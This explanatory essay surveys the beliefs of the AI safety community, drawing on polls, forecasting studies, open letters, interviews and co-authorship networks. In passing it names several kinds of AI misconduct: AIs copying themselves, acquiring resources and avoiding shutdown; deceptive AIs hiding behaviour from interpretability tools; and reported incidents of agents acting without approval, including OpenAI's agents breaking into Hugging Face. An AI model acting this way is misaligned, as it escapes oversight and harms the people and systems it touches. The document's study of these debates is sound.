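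In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees similar questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 who agreed to publication. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, which suggests that some gave much higher figures than the rest. Half gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033.

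Readers pointed out that the people invited were already likely to give such answers. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety, and AI ethicists would probably not go to a summit with that name. Critics also wondered whether memos that participants circulated for the summit had influenced the results, since several popular ones argued for more attention to the dangers of aligned AI. An organiser thought many people had filled in the survey before reading the memos.

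Those memos suggest that some people at the centre of the AI safety community now worry that obedient AI could concentrate power, so a critic can't assume that everyone there fears rogue AI most.

The typical estimate among worried people in these two surveys is also far below MIRI's figure of more than 90%. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but MIRI's view could be typical of worried people only if the respondents were very unrepresentative.

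### Polls about suffering

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked about values. It has a stake in the answers because it wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, including animals. It first put 14 statements to a panel of 14 named researchers and writers, including Scott Alexander and Cameron Berg, who used to conduct surveys at AE Studio. It then posted those statements and one more as polls on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 15 polls received 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 each, with many of the same people voting each time.

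Respondents rated statements from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). One statement was that work on s-risk is more important at the margin than work on existential risk, meaning that the next hour or dollar should go to s-risk. The panel averaged +1.2 and the wider community −1.2, the largest gap between the two groups on any question.

Howie Lempel, a commenter, objected to the panel's makeup. By his count, about five of the fourteen panelists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. He wrote that nobody would say close to half of alignment's core researchers work on these topics. CaML accepted the point and offered to acknowledge it at the top of its post instead of near the end.

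The objection is correct, and the panel's average would be unreliable even without it, because members disagreed more on this statement than on any other. With such varied answers, fourteen randomly chosen researchers could average +1.2 even if researchers as a whole were evenly divided.

The community's answers come from people who chose to vote on one forum, although CaML advertised the polls elsewhere. Both groups thought s-risk research was doing badly, and only 3 of 73 community voters agreed that it was on track. The groups differed more on a claim close to MIRI's pessimism, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their inner workings. In the community 84% agreed, while the panel was more doubtful.

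The polls show that people who share a concern about AI can rank extinction and suffering differently, but they can't be used to estimate how many safety researchers put suffering first.

### Two months of arguing with sceptics

While Field's respondents read for a few minutes, the 22 participants in a Forecasting Research Institute study argued about AI for two months, in April and May 2023. The study was an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the study.

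Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The institute expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned group. The institute therefore created the disagreement between the groups by its choice of participants.

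The sceptics read material by Holden Karnofsky and others on why AI might be dangerous. All participants made forecasts and debated on a moderated online platform. Every two weeks, they also had a call with a member of the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's position. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts:

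| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
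| Year AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Two months of argument changed the groups' forecasts very little. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4. One of them dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more possible. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

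Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the groups summarised each other's arguments well. This counts against the theory that sceptics are unconvinced because they haven't heard the case. It is much better evidence than Field's experiment because the sceptics had 80 hours instead of five minutes. The sample is tiny, though, and superforecasters may be harder to persuade than most people.

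#### The search for a crux

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. On the researchers' scale, learning whether the event happens would be worth 5–10% as much to her as knowing for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

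At least half the people in each group had a question roughly that informative. But a question that informs one person doesn't necessarily reduce the disagreement between two. The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if an evaluator found this, and the concerned group would worry less if several more years passed without such a finding. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap by about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

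People may have understood even this question differently. A reader of the version that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on LessWrong asked what avoiding shutdown involves. An AI that pays for copies of itself on several cloud services is much easier to build than one that breaks into secure computing centres and runs there undetected.

The groups also differed on what would change their minds. The concerned participants would be swayed most by answers to questions about alignment research, while the sceptics would look for evidence of lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress mattered little to either group.

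That last finding fits the earlier tournament, in which experts and superforecasters agreed more about the next few years than about extinction. They still differed on some short-term questions. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'. That may be a reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI, though Rosenberg and colleagues treat it as an open question how much short-term accuracy tells us about forecasts for 2100.

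#### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed mostly about timing, and their forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Nearly everyone expected very capable AI this century. Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of serious outcomes, and the concerned group gave 40%. The set included extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and very low human well-being caused by AI.

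The definition of an existential catastrophe also exaggerated the difference. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a permanent dictatorship over eight billion healthy people, and the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose power but live comfortably. One LessWrong reader roughly agreed with the concerned group on the probability of extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely, and so found the focus on extinction misleading.

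The two groups still disagreed when the question was broadened. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill most of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to different expectations about how soon AI would far outperform people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

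The two groups reached these views from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants thought of the large animals that vanished from most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

A commenter on the institute's summary doubted that this last difference was general, because the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to use a long argument, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Either could be true. Repeating the exercise on a different subject would test whether the same people still trusted long arguments.

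### Which answers predict which

The adversarial collaboration shows that a low probability doesn't determine what someone wants to do about a risk. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy would be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity. The second counts as concerned, even though the institute labelled them a sceptic. The institute also noticed that people within each group disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely, but it left the question of whether such differences affect their forecasts to later research.

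Among worried people, the most useful comparison would be between what they think the problem is and what they think should be done about it, but the published results of these surveys don't include it. AE Studio released its respondents' anonymous answers, so someone could partly make this comparison by checking whether support for a pause is higher among researchers who think alignment is off track, though those researchers have an obvious reason to want more time.

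AE Studio found only four conservatives in its sample, which shows that the field attracts few of them. But four people are far too few to reveal whether conservatives in the field hold different views about AI, so the sample's political uniformity is little evidence of whether people's politics and their opinions about AI are linked.

Field offers the closest evidence on whether values are linked to diagnosis, and he found little connection. Belief that some AIs may deserve moral consideration correlated only minimally with the other statements in his survey. His sample includes sceptics, which should inflate such correlations, so this belief is probably not part of a closely linked set of views, at least among AI researchers in general. It was popular among the seven safety researchers, but that group is too small to show why.

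Affiliation seems to predict risk estimates better. In Bensinger's survey, respondents from MIRI gave much higher estimates than the others did, as a reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted. The difference could arise because MIRI passes its views on to its staff or because it hires people who already agree with it. The survey had 44 respondents, so the MIRI group was small, but the difference is consistent with what MIRI has published.

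Other people's opinions also mattered in the adversarial collaboration, where one of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. This fits Converse's view that the ties between beliefs are mostly social, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. People who conform to their peers and people who trust their peers' judgement would give the same forecast. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask what they would do if their peers changed their minds for a bad reason.

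## Open letters, interviews and fieldwork

Surveys are usually anonymous, but people sign most open letters in public, so the signatures give some evidence of who believes what. That evidence is limited because people sign letters they only partly agree with, and whoever drafts a letter can leave out points that would divide the signatories.

### What four texts ask people to accept

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, is the longest of the four best-known texts, at about 600 words. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. It described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody can reliably control. But it also asked whether machines should flood people with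 propaganda or take over fulfilling jobs, and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Its other requests included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm caused by AI.

The prominent signatories include people from all four main currents. Nate Soares, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Critch signed, as did Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, who worked on alignment at DeepMind. Yudkowsky shares Soares's view of the danger but did not sign, explaining in *Time* magazine that the letter asked for too little.

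Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though they had not joined the call for a pause.

The 30-word Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, as a signatory. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatories. A preamble mentions worries ranging from lost livelihoods and liberties to extinction,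 so signatories could support the ban for different reasons.

People inside the AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. The signatories warned that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

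| Text | What it asserts or requests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | The race is out of control; companies should pause for six months; governments should regulate AI in several specific ways | Which danger matters most; what should happen after the pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The risk of extinction deserves global priority | How likely extinction is, how it would happen and what to do |
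| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Governments should ban superintelligence until two conditions hold | Why superintelligence is dangerous; what to do about today's AI |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI may soon outrun human control; governments should develop ways to slow it | When to use those tools, or whether to use them at all |

The extinction statement warns of a danger without proposing a remedy, so people who run AI companies could sign it. Hinton and Bannon could both sign the Statement on Superintelligence because it proposes a remedy without tying it to a particular danger. Either statement would probably have lost some of its best-known signatories if it had specified both.

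Suppose sympathetic readers each have an 80% chance of accepting any given claim, independently of the others. Then 80% of them can sincerely sign a text that makes one claim, but only about a third can sign one that makes five. The shorter text attracts a wider coalition, but readers can infer less from each signature about what else the person believes. Daniel, the invented researcher who fears what governments will do with obedient AI, might sign the pause letter for its line about unelected tech leaders, but he would have no particular reason to sign a sentence about extinction.

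An open letter's length affects the range of its signatories more than their number. The pause letter was long, but it had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 by the Future of Life Institute's count, and other counts are above 50,000. A short letter can have a narrow range of signatories if the organisers want one, as with *Pacing the Frontier*, which was for company employees.

### The employees who signed in July 2026

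akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of the list from the day it appeared. It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic therefore supplied 47% of the names, although Google is a far larger company.

The signatories include Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, and Rohin Shah and Alex Irpan of Google. The four had published fairly detailed and rather different accounts of the danger, which a reader could not reconstruct from the letter.

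Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That may explain why the letter asks for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Although signing was not an act of rebellion, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

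The letter also won support from thezvi, who is much more alarmed than its wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he endorsed the text and wrote that it noticeably raised his hope that people would not all die. A campaigner who wants a halt can welcome the letter as a first step, and an executive can sign it because it does not yet commit the company to anything.

The companies still disagreed on other questions. Willison compares the letter with another from the same summer, which supported open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign that second letter. In its reply, it denied ever calling for a ban on such models, but Dario Amodei repeated his fears about authoritarian governments and about people using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Support for pacing AI therefore does not predict a person's view on who should be allowed to have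 it.

### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper that was not peer-reviewed, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. In spring 2023 they emailed the first hundred people on the list with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 replies and spoke to 21 signatories.

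Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said he didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, although the letter he had signed called on it to stop.

A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, though Struckman and Kupiec take that wording from an anonymous signatory and give no exact count. People in that majority could still have thought a small risk was enough to act on. James Koppel, one of the few who worried most about extinction, thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

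The rest were motivated mainly by more immediate concerns. Most brought up job losses. Vardi expected a flood of convincing phishing emails. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, and Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought a handful of companies were becoming more powerful than most countries. Hardly anyone mentioned the environment.

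Some of these worries span both present harms and catastrophe. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, worried about voice-cloning fraud. He also feared that people might use AI to make poisons that killed large numbers, and that mass unemployment might end in violence. He thought there could be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right", which is close to MIRI's argument that nobody gets a second attempt. His worries cover misuse, structural risk and perhaps misalignment, so it would be hard to assign him to one school of thought.

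The signatories agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and they hoped the letter would make somebody pay attention. Winfield wanted regulators to notice. Reiner thought it would help cautious companies justify their caution. Joe Kwon, who worked on making AI models more reliable, would have been happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. With these aims, they had little reason to care whether every sentence in the letter was right.

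The organisers had expected this. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. The institute admitted that not all of them fully agreed with it, and told people who regarded human-level AI as hype that their view was acceptable too. The text is therefore decent evidence of the drafters' beliefs but not of those held by the thousands who signed it.

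Struckman and Kupiec's sample is also biased. Professors are more likely than company researchers to publish their email addresses, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain them. The interviews show that many early signatories did not share the drafters' main worry, but they cannot establish what proportion of all signatories did.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that he accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

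Coxon and Amodei both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Six weeks later, Coxon thought the danger was a reason to leave Anthropic, while Amodei was still running the company. *Pacing the Frontier* did not commit its signatories to a view on whether someone worried about the danger should help build frontier AI.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. That fits the July letter's argument that no company can slow down alone, but it also let Anthropic keep developing AI while calling for a slower pace. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

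Texas Public Radio presents the essay as a response to Coxon's accusations. The accusations may have affected its timing, but Amodei had already endorsed its main idea in July. He also had other reasons to write it, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents that summer in which their agents did things nobody had approved.

A resignation is better evidence of belief than a signature because the person gives up more. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity in the company had vested. His resignation shows how strongly he felt, but it doesn't show that he was right, and people who stay may believe just as sincerely that leaving would do no good.

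The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon, a nationalist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Both wanted tighter restrictions on AI, government oversight and companies that answer for the harm they do. They differed on nearly everything more specific:

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | An immediate pause until scientists establish clear safety rules | A slower pace |
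| Longer-term rule | A permanent ban on superintelligence | A national regulatory body |
| China | A treaty, to avoid an arms race | No access to American AI technology |

The last row would be the hardest to settle. Sanders's treaty needs China's cooperation, and Bannon said of the Chinese Communist Party that "we should cut them off". Sanders's permanent ban also goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence that Bannon signed, which allows for its ban to end. An alliance like theirs can draw attention and perhaps block a law that both men dislike, but they would have trouble writing a law together.

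Sanders and Bannon share a broad wish to restrain AI companies, which makes them useful for judging whether concern about AI forms one ideology. A politician's support for slowing AI down no longer reveals much about their other beliefs, but the American government responded as though it did. After Coxon resigned, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a real movement with an interest in AI safety, but it would be an odd label for either Sanders or Bannon.

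### What people in the field told an interviewer

Most signatories of open letters do not work on AI safety. Interviews can show whether people who do work on it agree with one another more than the signatories do. An earlier project, Vael Gates's *AI Risk Discussions*, presented AI researchers in general with the arguments about risk, so it shows more about how people react to the case for concern than about what divides those who accept it.

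McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, with 17 people in the field who all took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others emphasised instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. One worried more about people misusing models that anyone could download.

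They also disagreed about the technology. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Four thought a very fast takeoff was likely and one thought it unlikely. All these counts are minimums, because the conversations did not all cover the same topics and some people may have held views they didn't mention.

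David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, combined ideas from different schools. He told McLean that the underlying problem was humanity's failure to coordinate, as with climate change. This structural account often goes with the expectation of a slow catastrophe. But Krueger expected the failure to coordinate eventually to produce something close to the usual picture of a superintelligence out of control, and he found it plausible that the change from ordinary life to superhuman AI running amok could take less than a month.

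McLean also asked what the field had done wrong. Some people thought it had helped start a race by supporting the leading AI companies. Others thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause. Several common complaints were that the community was too theoretical, too insular and short of independent thought. McLean came away thinking the field was more split than an outsider would guess.

The sample probably understates the split. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but none of the MIRI staff McLean approached was available, so the school with the most definite opinions had nobody to defend it. The interviews also date from when GPT-4 was new, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

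### One community with many motives

For a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the "AI safety epistemic community" by looking at what its members do together, which is how sociologists usually study such groups. They use "epistemic community" to mean one with clearly defined shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP names Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as Ahmed's collaborators on the research.

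They illustrate the idea with an imaginary student interested in AI ethics. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of humanity. Their discussions about how to do the most good persuade her to work on the risks of AI, so she takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Eventually she notices that one community has shaped most of her big decisions.

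Ahmed and her colleagues studied four activities that hold the community together. Forums and career advice bring people in and introduce them to one another. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give them a reason to hurry. Research papers turn a moral worry into technical problems people can work on, and prize competitions pay people to work on problems the community has chosen. As members move into companies, universities and government, they take these habits with them.

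This explains well how a set of ideas could spread as one of Converse's packages, but it does not show that everybody accepts the whole package. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, carried on their dispute on a shared forum. Such a forum gives people a common vocabulary and list of questions, which they can also use to disagree.

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) looked at how effective altruists decide who counts as an expert. For the part on AI safety, they drew on 46 interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021, and on 15 later ones. They compared AI safety with two other causes effective altruists support: treating neglected tropical diseases and growing meat from cells.

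Effective altruists had to deal with an existing profession in tropical medicine, but they decided that AI safety didn't have one. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that no academic field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and certain people at MIRI. A funder who believes this has to rely on its own judgement about whom to support instead of simply asking established experts, and the people it supports then become the experts. One interviewee said of the movement's leading advocates that "everybody is self-taught".

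The interviewees disagreed about whether this had gone well. Some questioned how far a clever outsider could get by reading. One described the enormous expected values in longtermist arguments as something like "magic numbers". A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the movement's leaders cared more about existential risk than its ordinary members did. Taillandier and colleagues regard such disputes as central to effective altruism, which they think critics have too often treated as a single doctrine.

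One graduate student in computer science said he had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come into existence, persuaded him to work on it. His values may have changed how likely he thought disaster was, or only how much he thought it would matter. If he came to care more about future generations, a small chance of disaster could justify a career in AI safety even if his estimate of that chance never changed.

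Ahmed and her colleagues found one community, while Struckman and Kupiec found people with many different motives. Both can be right, partly because they studied different people. A group may draft a letter because of its members' shared beliefs, and outsiders may sign it for other reasons. Anyone who studies the group will find shared beliefs and regular meetings, while anyone who interviews the signatories will find a mixture of concerns. In the case of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute was the group that drafted it, and Vardi was one of the outsiders who signed.

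The explanation is incomplete, because McLean also found plenty of disagreement within the AI safety community. The findings differ there because the two studies measured different things. Ahmed and her colleagues described where people meet, what they read and who pays them, while McLean asked what they thought would happen. People can depend on the same forums and funders and still disagree about AI takeover, just as economists who publish in the same journals disagree about taxes. The main thing members of the community share is the judgement that the question matters enormously, which is also why they joined.

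### The dispute over insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have become insular, with their own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Coefficient Giving alone had spent more than $205 million on work related to transformative AI since January 2024. Many researchers live in a few neighbourhoods of the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where their friends and partners often work in the same field. Transformer warns that people in such places may mistake groupthink for truth.

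Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in the usual academic conferences. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming in AI with the attempts of fifty years ago to teach language to apes, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. The researchers also noted that most of the papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon.

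The researchers have a reasonable defence of their field's insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and overworked reviewers sometimes hand the job to ChatGPT. For years most academics regarded the subject as fringe, so those who cared about it had little choice but to organise themselves. These reasons explain why the field became insular, but they are a weaker justification for staying that way now that university students want to work on it.

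Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer. A closed community would be unlikely to fund an article about how closed it is, so the funding is weak evidence against the charge. But the funding also shows how much of the argument, including the criticism, depends on one source of money.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of the main claim, and found none. If the ten were a fair sample, the share of all alignment papers that mention such a check would probably be below 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations at some length.

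Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie coded them all himself. A larger study with a second coder is under way. The measure is also a problem, because a paper that reports a new result usually cannot cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. It would be fairer to check after two or three years whether anyone had repeated the work, and to do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers, where independent checks may also be rare.

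Navaie proposes a code of conduct that would require stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible harm is worse. One of its eight principles is independent verification, but the field is so small that it is hard to say who would count as independent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR carried out an outside investigation. METR is independent of OpenAI in the ordinary sense, but Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired people from organisations close to effective altruism. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies may well come from the same circles, because few people elsewhere have learned how to do the job.

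## Networks of co-authors and the divide from AI ethics

Papers list their authors, so anyone can find out which researchers work together without interviewing them. In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. A paper by Ann, Bola and Chen links each of them to the other two. If Chen later writes with Dev, Ann is two steps from Dev, even if they have never met.

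Homophily is the share of lines that join members of the same group. In a field with 100 safety researchers and 100 ethics researchers, choosing co-authors at random would keep about 50% of the lines within a group, so homophily of 80% would show a strong preference for one's own side. With 180 safety researchers and 20 ethics researchers, random choice would already keep 82% of the lines within a group, so 80% would show no such preference.

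### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, applied this measure to AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 about either field. In the resulting network, 83.1% of the lines joined two people on the same side. Their other figures imply that the two sides were similar in size, so random pairing would have given about 50%.

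The result depends on how the researchers decided which side a person was on. They drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics terms, such as "gender bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to discard almost half of the matching papers as not really about either field. Each remaining paper's score was the share of its matched terms that came from the safety list. Only 9.5% of the papers matched terms from both lists.

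Sorting papers by vocabulary can separate people who study the same thing. The lists put "scalable oversight" under safety and "meaningful human control" under ethics, though both are about people supervising machines. Researchers pick up vocabulary from the people they work with, so this method will tend to put collaborators on the same side.

The counts also depend on how the fields are defined. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), excludes general work on robustness and explainability from safety. Across ten conferences, nine of which Roytburg and Miller also used, Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers (4,226 against 2,182), whereas Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers.

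Another problem is that Roytburg and Miller labelled researchers as safety or ethics based on their papers. A joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors are likely to get the same label. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each researcher is labelled by the field of most of their papers. Even if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, two people who had written one paper together would have the same label 62.5% of the time.

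Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the link between people's labels and their papers, so it cannot correct for this effect. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together. The divide would probably survive, since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, but it might be smaller. Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, although 51% of the 4,564 researchers in the network had used terms from both lists.

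#### The people who connect the two fields

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Roytburg and Miller examine the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. They find that 88.1% of these chains run through the best-connected 5% of authors, or about 228 people. In the abstract, however, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, not authors.

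The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, and it would exist without any divide between safety and ethics. They also report that the top 1% of authors carry no chains once the 100 best-connected people are removed, but the top 1% is only about 46 people, all of whom are among those 100.

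In the co-author network, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Some of the distance between the fields may reflect how loosely ethics researchers are connected to one another.

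### A network of safety researchers alone

In 2026, doctoral students in the social sciences mapped the co-authorship network of 200 AI safety papers with 1,815 authors. More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two of them.

People with several affiliations linked much of the network. They made up less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two others. Most had changed jobs mid-career, often between a university and a company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but their researchers collaborated less with outsiders than academics did. The students compared the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

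The students found that co-authorship connects nearly everyone within safety, which is consistent with Roytburg and Miller's finding that relatively few co-authorships link safety to ethics.

It is also fairly easy for papers to form a single component. The students' 200 papers could do so with as few as 199 links through shared authors. Two hostile camps would still be one component if their only connection were one person who had written with both.

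The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers, following prominent researchers and checking the result against four expert reading lists. Readers of their draft objected to the selection. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the 200 in the collection. The same reader estimated that adding the output of similar programmes would bring in 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the collection. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and their fellows may list a university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are.

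Another reader noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, so the 200 papers represent what a few experts regard as the canon. Following prominent researchers from one paper to the next also favours papers that share authors, which makes a connected network more likely. The students agreed to test a larger collection. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword for fear of distorting the picture of a fragmented field, and the problems with Roytburg and Miller's word lists suggest their worry was reasonable.

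### Why the currents do not appear

Neither network distinguishes the MIRI view from prosaic alignment. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include both "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to accept correction) and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults), so someone who thinks only a halt can save humanity and someone whose job is testing chatbots would both count as safety researchers. The students coloured their network by type of employer, which does not show what anyone expects to go wrong.

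To find the schools of thought in a co-author network, someone would have to label researchers by their diagnosis of the danger and then measure homophily, which would show only whether people who agree tend to work together. Co-authors need to agree only on the paper they are writing. Hinton, Clark and Greaves co-authored one in September 2026 without adopting a common philosophy.

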